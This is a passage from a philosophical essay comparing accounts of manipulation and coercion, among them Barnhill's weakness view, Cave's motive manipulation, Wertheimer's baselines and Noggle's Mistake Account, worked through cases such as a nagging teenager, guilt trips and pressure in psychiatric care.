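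Special knowledge isn't sufficient for manipulation either. A woman who knows that her friend loves Schubert may use that knowledge to get him to a concert, but she is only telling him about something he has good reason to want. Special knowledge does make manipulation more effective, whether the manipulator is an old friend or a chatbot that adapts to its user. It may also make the manipulation a worse betrayal, since people often reveal their insecurities in confidence.

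Calling something a weakness still sounds odd if nearly everyone has it, though less so on Barnhill's definition than on Rudinow's. Rudinow's manipulator expects his target to give in where others would resist, so Rudinow's definition requires comparing the target with other people. Barnhill compares the target's response with an ideal, and everyone can fall short of an ideal in the same way.

### Motives the target doesn't know about

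The philosopher Eric Cave focuses instead on motives the target is unaware of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he distinguishes "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from unconscious "non-concern motives". He uses the term "motive manipulation" for influence that engages the unconscious ones. In one of his examples, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and they miss the opening.

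The man doesn't need to deceive her. He could trigger her compulsion by asking whether she turned the stove off, which is not a lie, and she may know that he doesn't want to see the play. But she doesn't recognise the compulsion. If she did, she could discount it, so this kind of influence depends on her ignorance, though he need not have caused it.

Cave (2014), in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, goes further and separates manipulation of this kind from deception. In his main example, taken from Neil Strauss's book *The Game*, a pickup artist asks a waitress questions that revive her memories of being attracted to someone, then uses gestures, touches and objects to attach those feelings to himself. Cave objects that this changes her motives without giving her any reason, real or apparent, to change them. A lie she believed would give her an apparent reason, so although it would wrong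 her in another way, it would not bypass her reasoning in Cave's sense.

This fits the stove and the waitress well, but little everyday manipulation is like that. Cave doesn't claim otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that none of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya would meet the standard. Cheney's flattery would count only if Bush didn't know that he himself wanted to seem tough.

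Cave himself raises a difficult case. Pat has resolved not to have sex with Sam for a month, to think about whether they should stay together. Sam dislikes the resolution and one evening charms and touches Pat until Pat's desire overwhelms the resolution. Cave thinks there is something wrong with this seduction, but his principle doesn't explain it, because Sam only strengthens a desire that Pat already has and is fully aware of. Barnhill can explain it more easily, because she counts sexual appetites among the traits that make people act against their resolutions, and on her account it doesn't matter whether Pat knows about the desire.

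### Generosity, conscience and love

Barnhill lists low self-esteem, a neurotic character "or just tender-heartedness" among the traits that guilt trips exploit. Few people would object to calling vanity or insecurity a weakness, but tender-heartedness is a less clear case. Tender-hearted people do get called soft, yet it is hard to see a fault in someone who responds to real suffering with the sympathy it deserves.

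Barnhill's definition gives a better answer than her list. A trait is a weakness only if it makes someone likely to fall short of an ideal in ways that are typically bad for her. Generous people often give up money and time, but a woman who gives to people in need is not falling short of an ideal. On Barnhill's definition, then, her generosity is not a weakness, and a charity that asks her for help because she is generous is not manipulating her, which seems right.

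Now suppose her nephew could pay his own rent but would rather not. He tells her so, and adds, truthfully, that she is the only one in the family who has never said no to him. She pays. Barnhill could say that her generosity is a contextual weakness, because here it leads her to give more than he has any claim to. But then any good trait becomes a weakness whenever an influencer gets a bad response out of it. We have to decide that the aunt should have refused before we can call her generosity a weakness. Barnhill more or less accepts this, since she says that the definition in terms of weakness is almost equivalent to the earlier one. The definition still depends on the ideals and the target's interests, and "weakness" is a convenient name for whatever trait led to the bad response.

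Appeals to conscience are similar. Suppose a man reminds a scrupulous colleague that she promised to cover his shift. If he needs the cover and she is free, he is giving her a good reason. If her child has just fallen ill, and he thinks she should stay home but knows she can't bear to break her word, he is exploiting her. Her conscience is the same in both cases, and he may use the same words. The difference is whether the promise deserves the weight he wants her to give it.

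The role of conscience also raises a problem for the clause about self-interest. Barnhill notes that the re-election case is the reverse of a guilt trip. The target of a guilt trip feels too much guilt and neglects her own interests, while Bush feels too little and pursues his too hard. On her account, only someone who makes the target too self-sacrificing is a manipulator. Ordinary language gives her some support, because it is more natural to say that Rove corrupts Bush than that he manipulates him. But philosophers since Plato have argued that doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer. If they are right, starting a war to win an election is against Bush's interests even if he wins, and Barnhill loses her reason for treating Rove and Cheney differently. To keep the distinction, she needs a narrower idea of self-interest, on which acting wrongly can benefit the wrongdoer.

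A manipulator can also play on love. Fischer and Illies (2018) observe in *Modulated Feelings* that Iago exploits Roderigo's "love-induced blindness". Such blindness may be a weakness, but love does not always make people blind. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job abroad, and her husband would be miserable there. His misery is a real consideration for someone who loves him, and he is entitled to mention it. But if they have agreed that her career comes first this time, and he mopes around the house to change her mind, he is doing what Hansel did to Gretel. We can object to this without thinking that her love is a defect.

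A better version of the weakness account would therefore not require the trait to be a defect. A manipulator can use any disposition, good or bad, as long as he uses it to get a response that is worse than it should be. This version would also explain what makes a feature of someone's motivation "manipulable", which Kligman and Culver left open.

It would still leave the problem of judging the response. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller write about manipulative selling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire complained that they inferred manipulation from choices that seemed irrational to them, and showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Noggle's original standard avoids that danger because it depends only on whether the influencer thought the response was bad, but it also clears Egon of manipulation. By 2022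 Barnhill had come to think that for many practical purposes a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether they are right to object.

Even the revised account applies only to people who respond badly. Someone may also give in because the influencer has made refusing so unpleasant that giving in is sensible, and then none of that person's dispositions, good or bad, has caused a mistake.

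## An intimidated patient and the scale from pressure to coercion

A doctor wants her patient to take a drug, but he isn't convinced that he should. She makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He is intimidated and thinks they will get on better if he agrees, so he takes the drug. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) use this case in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, written with Nancy King, to explain what it means to act free of another person's control. They compare it with two simpler cases, one in which the doctor gives the patient good reasons to take the drug and one in which she coerces him. The intimidated patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but refusing would be "awkward and difficult". Faden and Beauchamp classify such in-between cases as manipulation.

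The patient may not have any special weakness, since many confident people find it hard to refuse a doctor in person. He also may not be making a mistake, because if he will depend on this doctor for years, he has a reason to stay on good terms with her. The weakness account therefore doesn't explain much about his case. On the pressure account, the doctor manipulates him because she has made refusing unpleasant.

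This suggests a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at zero, coercion at the top and manipulation in between. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's more detailed scale, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, runs from compulsion through coercion to manipulation, and then down to persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Feinberg thought the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act falls somewhere around manipulation or persuasion. In 2009 Sapir Handelman added one dimension that runs from persuasion to outright lying, and another for how much control the influence exerts. A doctor who scowls and a doctor who exaggerates the danger of refusing can then be equally far from rational persuasion, but in different directions.

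Few of these authors think that all manipulation is pressure. Faden and Beauchamp divide it into manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation, so a doctor who lied about the drug could manipulate her patient without pressuring him. Handelman's dimension for lying also allows for this. Feinberg's ranking doesn't settle the matter, since one can rank manipulation by its force without thinking that force is what makes it manipulation. The pressure account therefore doesn't need to claim that all manipulation is pressure. But the landlord whose tenant signed for two years to avoid a higher rent is still a problem for it.

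### What the doctor might do instead

Suppose the doctor only looks disappointed. Most patients would find this mildly unpleasant, although someone who dreads upsetting people might find it hard to bear. The doctor hasn't made a threat, because she hasn't said she will do anything if the patient refuses. She may not even know that her face has changed. She is surely entitled to be disappointed when a patient turns down a drug she thinks he needs.

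Doctors can also use their feelings deliberately. *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* (2019) reports interviews with psychiatric staff. Some said they used their relationship almost all the time with patients who trusted them, while others thought this was wrong. One described telling suicidal patients, "I'd be really sad if you took your own life." That is probably true, and it is relevant to a patient who believes that nobody would miss him. But when a doctor puts on a sad face about a cholesterol pill, her feelings have very little to do with whether the patient should take it.

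Now suppose she says that she will stop treating him unless he takes the drug. The pressure this puts on him depends on where else he can go. In a city full of doctors it may be a nuisance, but if he is seriously ill and has no other doctor it may be decisive. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler et al., 2024) quotes a psychiatric patient who had entered hospital voluntarily, was too sick to manage at home, and took the pills because refusing would have meant being discharged. "So I was forced," the patient said. Whether the doctor is entitled to stop is a separate question. If the drug is an antibiotic without which an operation would be too dangerous, she can reasonably refuse to operate. But if the drug is for his cholesterol and she says she will stop treating his epilepsy, she is threatening to withhold care that he should get anyway.

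Finally, suppose she says she will have him declared incompetent, so that other people will make his medical decisions. The pressure is now very strong, because he could lose his say over every later treatment as well as this one. If he is competent, she isn't entitled to do it. If she sincerely doubts that he is, she may have a duty to have him assessed, but swallowing a pill would not make him competent. Her willingness to drop the matter if he agrees suggests that she is using the procedure only to get her way.

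### Threats, offers and baselines

It is hard to say whether a doctor who will stop treating her patient is threatening him. Most recent work on the question starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another out of doing something if he aims to stop her and credibly tells her he will bring about a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it, and she then holds back partly to avoid that consequence.

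These conditions don't yet distinguish a robber's threat from a travel agent's offer. The robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse. The agent will give her a holiday only if she pays. To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome she likes less with a baseline, roughly the situation she would have been in without the proposal. The robber makes a threat because getting hurt is worse than that baseline, while the agent makes an offer because having no holiday is no worse than it.

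The baseline is easy to find in those cases. But Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and what people expect can differ from what they have a right to expect. In one of his examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a human being, and it seems clear that a slave who agrees is being coerced. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used whichever one the recipient would prefer. Michael Gorr proposed going by the recipient's preferences in every case. But employees would prefer to get their pay without working, and an employer who says he fires people who never turn up isn't coercing them.

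Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies on morality instead. For Wertheimer, a proposal is a threat if the speaker indicates he will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. It coerces her only if it also leaves her no reasonable alternative. Hempeler and colleagues give the example of a cashier who empties the till for a man because he threatens to take one of her sandwiches. The man has threatened her but not coerced her, because she could reasonably have let him have the sandwich.

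Whether a statement is a threat or an offer can depend on the patient's rights. Suppose a staff member tells a psychiatric patient that he can't leave the hospital unless he takes his medication. If he came in voluntarily and has a right to leave, this is a threat. If a court committed him for six weeks and he has since been granted leave on condition that he takes the medication, the same words are an offer.

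By Wertheimer's test, the look of disappointment is not a threat, since patients have no right to a doctor who is pleased with them. The doctor who won't treat her patient's epilepsy makes a threat, and so does the one who would have a competent man declared incompetent, which leaves him no reasonable alternative. The original case is less clear because the doctor hasn't said what she will do if the patient refuses, and he can't easily ask. If she will only be upset, she isn't threatening to take away anything he is entitled to. But if she will also keep him waiting, cut his appointments short or stop returning his calls, he will lose care that he should get even if he refuses.

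### The coercer's power

Wertheimer's test makes lawful coercion hard to describe. A policeman who points a gun at a robber and orders him to release his victim violates none of the robber's rights, so by that test the policeman isn't coercing him. Scott Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, rejects this result because it obscures why the state may stop private groups from enforcing their own demands, even when their purposes are noble. He also objects that theories like Nozick's treat the coercer like a natural disaster, which sets up an unpleasant choice and then disappears. Real coercers pick their victims, change their demands and may return with more. For Anderson, coercing someone means using power over her to constrain what she does, and the clearest example of such power is the power to use force.

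Power also helps explain why people believe threats. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually takes effort or risk and gains the coercer nothing, so she might expect him to back down. She can't safely count on that if he is much stronger and could hurt her with little effort or risk. A weaker coercer can make his threats believable by bluffing about his power, as a robber does with a realistic fake gun. The doctor may be bluffing too. Perhaps she can't have anyone declared incompetent on her word alone, but her patient may well believe her if he knows of people who lost control of their treatment after a doctor's report.

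When power is very unequal, people may give in without any threat. Hempeler and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Rhodes, in which a notorious mobster asks a grocer for a basket of apples below the market price. The mobster means no harm, but the grocer is afraid of him and sells. They then describe Alex, whose psychiatrist has no legal grounds to keep him in hospital and only tries to persuade him to stay. A security guard is sitting outside the door, and a bench in the corner is like the one staff once strapped Alex to. Alex says he'll stay. Hempeler and colleagues argue that this is coercion, because Alex has good reason to believe that refusing will make him worse off, whether or not it really would.

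They are right that Alex has little choice, but it is odd to say that the mobster coerces the grocer if he just wants cheap apples and doesn't realise how he comes across. Michael Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, distinguishes being subject to someone's will from being subjected to it by that person. A violent husband may be too self-absorbed to notice that his wife always does what he wants because she fears his temper. He is not subjecting her to his will, even though she is subject to it. Likewise, a doctor who doesn't know that her patients are afraid of her doesn't seem to be subjecting them to her will. If she does know, and looks disappointed because of what they will infer from it, she can't excuse herself by saying that she never made a threat.

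### Is there a single scale?

Garnett also describes two pharmacists, in cases modelled on Wertheimer's. Each will give a customer a medicine he urgently needs only if he pays $50. One runs a private pharmacy and is charging a reasonable price. The other works in a publicly funded pharmacy that has to provide the medicine for free, and she is demanding a bribe. The customers are under the same pressure, but only the one who paid the bribe could justifiably demand his money back on the grounds that the pharmacist coerced him. If so, the amount of pressure can't be the only thing that separates coercion from milder forms of influence.

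Weak threats and tempting offers raise the same problem. The man who threatens to take the cashier's sandwich is doing the same kind of thing as a robber, only with less at stake. A hospital that honestly offers a nurse three times her salary is not, although she may find it almost impossible to refuse. Feinberg's account of coercion depends on how much pressure a proposal puts on the will. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes some extremely tempting offers coercive. It also means that threatening to pat a man on the back could coerce him, if he dreads that as much as Clara dreads spiders.

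People who draw such scales disagree about the order. Feinberg put enticement below persuasion. The psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum devised a scale for mental healthcare that starts with persuasion, followed by the use of personal relationships, then inducements, and finally threats. On their scale, giving a patient a cigarette for taking his pills is stronger pressure than making him feel that he has let his doctor down. The staff in *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* saw no problem with small inducements but disagreed about using the relationship. Those who objected may have done so for reasons unrelated to the strength of the pressure, which a scale of strength would not capture.

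Golay, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Is the continuum of coercion in psychiatry really a continuum?*, tested the usual order from pressure to coercion on 456 psychiatric patients, most of them in Swiss hospitals. Formal coercion, which in Switzerland means at least involuntary hospitalisation, had been experienced by 267 of them. Far fewer reported being pressured to accept treatment through their housing, money or criminal charges, and only 31 reported pressure involving child custody. Patients who reported such pressures had usually experienced formal coercion too, but most patients who had experienced formal coercion did not report the other pressures. Golay and colleagues conclude that these pressures may be more severe than formal coercion.

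The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Their statistical model treats rarer experiences as more severe, but pressure over custody is bound to be rare because no one can use it on a patient without children. They acknowledge that they did not ask patients how severe each experience was. The results show which experiences tend to go together but do not establish which are hardest to resist.

Defenders of the scale have a good reply to the pharmacists. Faden and Beauchamp want to know whether a patient has really consented, and a patient too frightened to refuse hasn't made the decision his own, even if his doctor acted within her rights. Garnett similarly argues that people use "coercion" for two different ideas. One is about who has wronged whom, which depends on rights. The other is about how badly a person's life goes when someone else controls her, and a scale of pressure suits that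 idea much better.

The reply is strongest if the scale measures how bad it would be to refuse rather than how much the target wants to accept. The nurse can turn down the new job and be no worse off, so the offer puts no pressure on her, however tempting it is. Garnett also sets a threshold below which a threat doesn't subject anyone to another person's will at all. If someone threatens to pour your tea down the sink, you can let him, and the cashier could have treated the threat to her sandwich the same way.

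But going without the medicine would be equally bad for both pharmacists' customers, so they belong at the same point on the scale. A defender can accept this, since neither customer has much choice. But we can't tell what the pharmacists are doing without knowing what each customer was entitled to. Sometimes we also have to know who made the alternatives so bad. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts work for a pittance. If the employer has kept her there by preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. If bad luck stranded her, the employer may be exploiting her, but he isn't coercing her.

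A scale of pressure is therefore useful for judging how free someone was to refuse, but it isn't enough to identify manipulation. The private pharmacist puts her customer under a good deal of pressure without coercing or manipulating him.

### Votes announced before a secret ballot

Pressure can come from a group practice as well as from one person with a proposal. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes faculty meetings at which everyone has to announce their vote before casting a secret ballot, in order to reach consensus. Nobody makes a threat, and perhaps nobody is orchestrating anything, but the practice makes it harder for most people to dissent. Greenspan thinks it compromises their autonomy even if it is justified overall.

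Suppose a lecturer on a temporary contract opposes an appointment that her head of department wants. A secret ballot would let her vote against it safely. If she has to announce her vote, she must either oppose him in public, support someone she thinks is unsuitable, or announce one vote and cast another. She will expect him to remember this when her contract comes up for renewal, so he doesn't need to say it.

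Nozick's conditions don't cover this, since nobody has told her that anything will happen to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion excludes mere disapproval by stipulation, though it mentions that John Stuart Mill took disapproval seriously. Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that for people who depend on the goodwill of others, public opinion can be as effective as the law.

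If members gave their reasons before voting, the lecturer might learn something and change her mind. If she hears only how the others will vote, she learns much less about the candidate than about who will be annoyed with her. It is doubtful that anyone is manipulating her if the practice is just an old department habit. But the head of department is manipulating her if he introduced it this year because he knew that she would object.

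Greenspan presents the meeting as an exception to her general view that cases of manipulation seem to "have a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. In one of her main examples, a psychology class conditions its behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room by giving him approving looks only when he stands elsewhere. He faces something like a threat, because the students will withdraw their attention if he goes back. Nobody has told him anything false, but he doesn't know that they planned it. His ignorance makes the pressure more effective, since their bored faces would bother him less if he knew they were acting.

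The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Greenspan to hold that manipulation contains elements of both pressure and deception. It objects that peer pressure can occur without false belief, and misdirection without pressure. The objection is correct, but Greenspan largely anticipates it. She writes that incomplete information "does not always seem to be a factor", and everyone at the faculty meeting can see what is going on. Her view works better as a description of how pressure and deception often combine. For example, the intimidated patient may overestimate the consequences of his doctor's annoyance, and the doctor may not correct him.

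### Pressure and bargaining

The pressure account still has to explain the difference between the doctor and the landlord. It can't be the strength of the pressure, because a rent increase could frighten a poor tenant far more than a frown frightens a patient. Bargainers also announce unwelcome consequences, as an employee does when she says she will resign unless she gets a raise, so that can't be the difference either.

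In one of Garnett's cases, a woman (we can suppose) is dating a man who can't imagine a worthwhile life without her. His religious practices irritate her, so she says she will leave him unless he cuts ties with his religious community. She has every right to leave, just as the employee has every right to resign, but her ultimatum looks much less like ordinary bargaining.

Greenspan suggests that some manipulators prevent the other person from negotiating the terms of the exchange. She describes a boss who presents every onerous task as an alternative to a worse one he might have assigned. One of her students reported a version in which employees also had to talk as though they had volunteered. They may have known exactly what was going on, but they could hardly dispute terms that nobody was allowed to mention. The landlord's tenant can propose eighteen months at the old rent, but the patient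 can't easily offer to take half the dose in return for his doctor not getting angry, because she would deny that her mood was ever part of a deal.

Other manipulators state their terms openly. Irving can tell Tonya that he will sulk if she does Y, and she could haggle with him. Grant Lamond's account of coercive threats suggests a different test. He argues that someone who makes such a threat proposes to do something *because* the recipient won't like it. The landlord may charge more for short leases because finding new tenants costs him money, and he would do so even if this tenant didn't mind paying. Irving would have no reason to sulk if Tonya didn't mind. But the test also applies to strikes, which are a normal part of bargaining, since a union calls a strike because the employer will dislike it.

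A strike may differ from a sulk in that strikers withhold the labor whose price is in dispute. A doctor should show her patient goodwill whether or not he consents, and his decision should depend on what the drug will do for him. Stephen White makes a related point about emotional blackmail. The blackmailer may have every right to do what he threatens, but by making it depend on his target's choice, he makes her responsible for preventing it, and that may be an unfair burden.

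This would explain what is wrong with the religious ultimatum if the man's faith merely irritates his partner. If he were giving half of the couple's savings to his community, her complaint would be about their life together, and the ultimatum would seem much more like honest bargaining.

On this proposal, pressure short of coercion is manipulative when the influencer attaches an unpleasant consequence to a choice and that consequence has no proper connection with the choice. People will disagree about which consequences are properly connected, and Greenspan would say the question is whether the terms are fair. But the proposal doesn't imply that manipulation is always wrong. A doctor's mood is no part of the case for taking a drug, yet we can still think she was right to use her mood to pressure her patient if doing so saved his life. The proposal also doesn't settle whether the patient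 made a mistake by giving in. He may have sensibly decided that good relations with his doctor were worth taking a daily pill, or he may have thought he ought to refuse but couldn't bring himself to.

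## Guilt trips and nagging as pressure to act against one's own judgment

In one of Barnhill's cases, Mike makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty about a holiday that she cancels it. In another, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. When Mike finds out, he keeps telling her over a weekend together that it was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels very guilty and returns it. According to Barnhill, Mike manipulates Janice over the holiday but not over the embezzlement.

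Mike repeats himself all weekend in both cases, and Janice feels terrible both times, so the amount of pressure can't explain the difference. Barnhill thinks it depends on whether Mike considers the guilt appropriate. An embezzler ought to feel guilty, but a grown woman who books a holiday has done nothing wrong, and Mike doesn't believe that she has. He objects because he thinks she should save her money, but he talks about danger because that makes her feel guilty.

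Mike's hidden motive makes him look worse, but he could guilt-trip Janice without one. Suppose he really is frightened and says so. A loving daughter might want to take his fear into account, perhaps by phoning home every day. But if he knows his fear isn't a good enough reason for her to cancel, and keeps bringing it up until she does, he is still manipulating her. The case is less clear if he sincerely believes that a good daughter would stay at home. If his own ideals are the standard, he isn't manipulating her, although Janice would probably disagree.

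Cohen accepts that making someone feel guilty about a real wrong is usually not manipulative, but he thinks one can "rub it in" manipulatively. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what, and in what language. Suppose Mike brings up the embezzlement at dinner, in front of Janice's children, and again at every meal until she pays. She may feel no more guilt than she deserves, but she may return the money just to get through a meal in peace.

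Massimo Renzo's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could explain what is manipulative about these dinners. Renzo holds that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Janice has an excellent reason to return the money, since it isn't hers, but Mike gets her to return it for the sake of a quiet dinner. Many people would forgive him, but he still seems to have manipulated her.

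### Choosing the lesser good

Guilt could lead Janice to cancel her holiday in two ways. She might come to feel that going would be cruel to her parents. Or she might think all along that the guilt is silly and that she ought to go, but cancel because she can't stand another hour of it. Philosophers call the second choice akratic, meaning that she makes it against her own judgment of what is best. Staying in bed when you think you should get up is a more familiar example.

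In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle uses akratic choices, those made against one's own judgment, to explain what pressure and trickery have in common. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically. An influencer who wants someone to do X can reward her for doing it, or penalize her for refusing, until X is her best option. A landlord does this when he charges more for a short lease. An influencer can also add an incentive too small to make X her best option and count on her to give in anyway. Noggle counts only the second method as manipulative pressure. He writes, in a passage Cohen quotes, that it "relies on the target's propensity to act akratically".

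Trickery, in Noggle's sense, covers any attempt to move one of the target's psychological levers away from its ideal setting, so it includes making Janice feel that an ordinary holiday would be cruel. Trickery and manipulative pressure therefore both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Noggle developed this idea into the Mistake Account in his 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*. The account handles Mike's guilt trip well, since he induces a mistake whether Janice cancels because she thinks she is being cruel or because she wants the guilt to stop.

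The proposal also connects the weakness and pressure accounts. Rudinow thought that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness, but it was hard to find one in the patient whose doctor intimidated him. On Noggle's view, the patient doesn't need to be unusually timid, because nearly everyone sometimes gives too much weight to an unpleasant moment that is about to happen. The doctor can exploit that tendency without knowing anything special about him. She manipulates him only if he gives in while thinking that he ought to refuse, and the same test applies to Clara and her colleague's spider.

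### A week of nagging

A teenager wants a new phone, and his mother thinks he shouldn't have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing is worth 10 to her, counting the money, his sleep and his schoolwork, and that avoiding an evening of nagging is worth 3. If he will have forgotten about the phone by tomorrow, giving in tonight leaves her 7 worse off. If she sees this and buys the phone anyway, she has acted akratically, or against her own better judgment, and Noggle can say that her son manipulated her.

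Now suppose her son is so stubborn that he is certain to nag her for six more evenings, from Monday to Saturday, unless she buys the phone. She values refusing at 10 and avoiding those six evenings of nagging at 18, so giving in leaves her 8 better off and is reasonable.

Parents are rarely certain how long a child will keep nagging. Suppose a mother counts each evening of nagging as a harm of 3 and giving in as a harm of 10. Let p be the chance, on any evening her son nags, that he will nag again the next. If he is sure to nag tonight, the expected number of evenings is 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p), and the expected harm is 3/(1 − p). This is more than 10 when p is above 0.7, so she has reason to give in even without being certain he will continue, as long as each evening she thinks he is more than 70% likely to start again the next day.

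Giving in may also teach him that nagging works. If she expects that lesson to leave her worse off by another 9 over the next few years, refusing is worth 19 rather than 10, and buying the phone is a mistake even with six evenings ahead of her. So by Noggle's standard, whether her son has manipulated her can depend on what he will be like at seventeen.

Even without that complication, the answer can change during the week. The nagging ahead of her adds up to 18 on Monday, 15 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday. She gives up 10 by buying the phone, so she could reasonably give in on any of those days. By Thursday only three evenings are left, which add up to 9, so she would give up more than she avoided. Her son has done the same thing every evening, but on Noggle's account he manipulates her if she gives in on Thursday and not if she gives in on Monday. The difference makes some sense, because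 a mother who buys the phone on Monday has thought ahead, while one who buys it after holding out for three evenings seems to have been too worn down to finish what she started.

### Wearing someone down

The philosopher Michael Cholbi discusses this kind of wearing down in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* (2014). "Ego depletion" is the psychological theory that self-control is a limited resource, so using it now leaves less for later. If the theory is right, the mother has less self-control on Thursday because she used much of it earlier in the week. Cholbi argues that manipulators can exploit this by creating surroundings that drain people's willpower. A person who would normally resist may then form an intention that doesn't reflect what she cares about.

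*Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) applies the idea to marketing and argues that draining customers' willpower is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink. The charge is serious, but the wrong may not be manipulation. Barnhill would not say that a father manipulates his daughter by secretly giving her ecstasy, and the same reasoning might apply to draining someone's willpower if it is like drugging her.

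The mother may also give in on Thursday for a different reason. Perhaps she is so tired by then that the unpleasantness of an evening of nagging rises from 3 to 4. The remaining three evenings then add up to 12, and buying the phone is sensible again. An observer could not tell whether she had lost the strength to act on her judgment or had changed it because refusing had become more unpleasant. But the difference matters for Noggle's account, because her choice is akratic only if she lost the strength to act on her judgment.

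*Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, a reply to Cholbi, similarly objects that the experiments did not control for what participants judged best, all things considered. Someone who gives up on a task after an earlier effort may have run out of self-control, or she may have decided that she had done enough for the experimenter.

The effect itself has also replicated poorly. In 2016, psychologists at 23 laboratories published a preregistered test on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, a larger project with 36 laboratories also found very little. These experiments use short tasks, so they don't rule out that a week of nagging can wear people down. But Cholbi relied on a general claim about willpower that now has weak support. Noggle doesn't need that claim, since people can act against their own judgment because they are tired, embarrassed or fed up, whether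 or not willpower is a resource that runs out.

### When giving in is sensible

If the mother buys the phone on Monday, with six evenings of nagging ahead of her, nothing has worn her down yet and she makes no mistake. Noggle's account therefore implies that her son isn't manipulating her. Noggle, as quoted by Cohen, writes that manipulative pressure "can only succeed when the target mistakenly chooses the lesser good", and on Monday giving in is the greater good. The son has made refusing worse for her, much as the landlord does. The trouble with this account is that a boy who would be manipulating his mother by nagging her for one evening could avoid manipulating her by making it certain that he will nag her for six.

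Noggle could reply that the son's aim matters. In his 2020 paper, he describes manipulation as the *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. A boy who hopes his mother will give in tonight against her better judgment is attempting this, even if she calmly decides that refusing isn't worth a week of nagging. This reply covers a boy who nags with that aim, but most children who nag just want the phone and have no opinion on whether their mother would be making a mistake.

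Noggle could also call the week of nagging situational manipulation, as he does Smith's scene on the water tower. But situational manipulation of this kind doesn't require a mistake, and the 2025 book treats nagging and emotional blackmail as ordinary manipulation, which is always supposed to induce mistakes. It would be awkward if nagging counted as ordinary manipulation when it lasted an evening but not when it lasted a week.

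Emotional blackmail makes the problem worse because the threatened loss can be much larger. Irving tells Tonya that he will stop being her friend if she does Y, and he means it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Y is worth 10 to her and the friendship is worth 20. She gives up Y and is 10 better off than if she had defied him. Irving hasn't tricked her, and she hasn't acted against her own judgment. He probably hasn't coerced her either, since most people would find life without Irving an acceptable alternative. On the Mistake Account, he hasn't manipulated her, but he would have manipulated her if he had threatened only to sulk for an evening and she had given in because she can't bear sulking. Most people would find it odd to call only the milder threat manipulative.

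A defender of Noggle could say that Tonya overestimates the friendship. A man who would drop her over Y is not much of a friend, and emotional blackmailers often rely on their targets not to draw that conclusion. But Tonya might draw it, decide that the friendship is now worth only 12 to her, and still sensibly give up Y to keep it. She would be entitled to resent how Irving got his way.

Cohen's criticism rests on a case with much gentler pressure, Barnhill's camping trip, in which the reluctant parent sensibly agrees to go. Cohen calls this a clear case of pressure manipulation in which nobody makes a mistake, and he thinks Noggle would be wrong to reply that a rational response proves there was no manipulation. He also thinks we can't set the case aside on the grounds that the partner changed the parent's circumstances. Ordinary usage counts such cases as manipulation, and there is no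 sharp line between influencing a person's circumstances and influencing the person.

This objection seems right, and it applies to both the mother on Monday and Tonya. Some of Cohen's other counterexamples are less convincing. In one, a shrewd beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and approaches the father when his hand is in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives some money, in keeping with his own values. Cohen says the beggar has manipulated him without leading him astray. But the beggar's need is a good reason to give, and one could say the beggar only chose a moment when that need would be hard to ignore.

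In another example, a woman can't make final decisions, though everyone can see that she will end up choosing x and that x is best for her by her own standards. A friend rushes and prods her until she shouts that she will choose x. The friend pressured her, but also helped her do what she already thought best. It isn't obvious that the friend was manipulating her rather than being impatient.

Cohen also questions whether giving in against one's own judgment is always a mistake. Healthy people doubt themselves a little and sometimes let others sway them, even when nobody can explain why they should. In his view, they do this because they have learned when to trust other people, not because they calculate how much effort resistance is worth. A man who thinks he should stay in, but whose friends badger him into coming out for the evening, may be better for having such friends and for being the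 kind of person who gives in to them. This is a difficulty for Noggle, but it doesn't help decide whether the friends manipulated the man.

Another objection is that the kind of incentive matters, as well as its size. Noggle looks for a response out of proportion to the size of the incentive, but Cohen points out that incentives of the same size can seem very different. Withdrawing encouragement from someone can be as hard to bear as withdrawing welfare support, but it is more likely to seem manipulative, while withdrawing welfare support is more likely to seem coercive.

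The idea that an unpleasant consequence must be properly connected to the choice works better here. Quiet evenings at home, whether one or six, have nothing to do with whether a boy should own a phone, so this idea explains why the mother has a complaint on Monday as well as on Thursday. It is less useful for the guilt trip, because Mike doesn't threaten to do anything if Janice goes to Brazil. He makes her feel worse about going than she should, which Noggle's account explains better.

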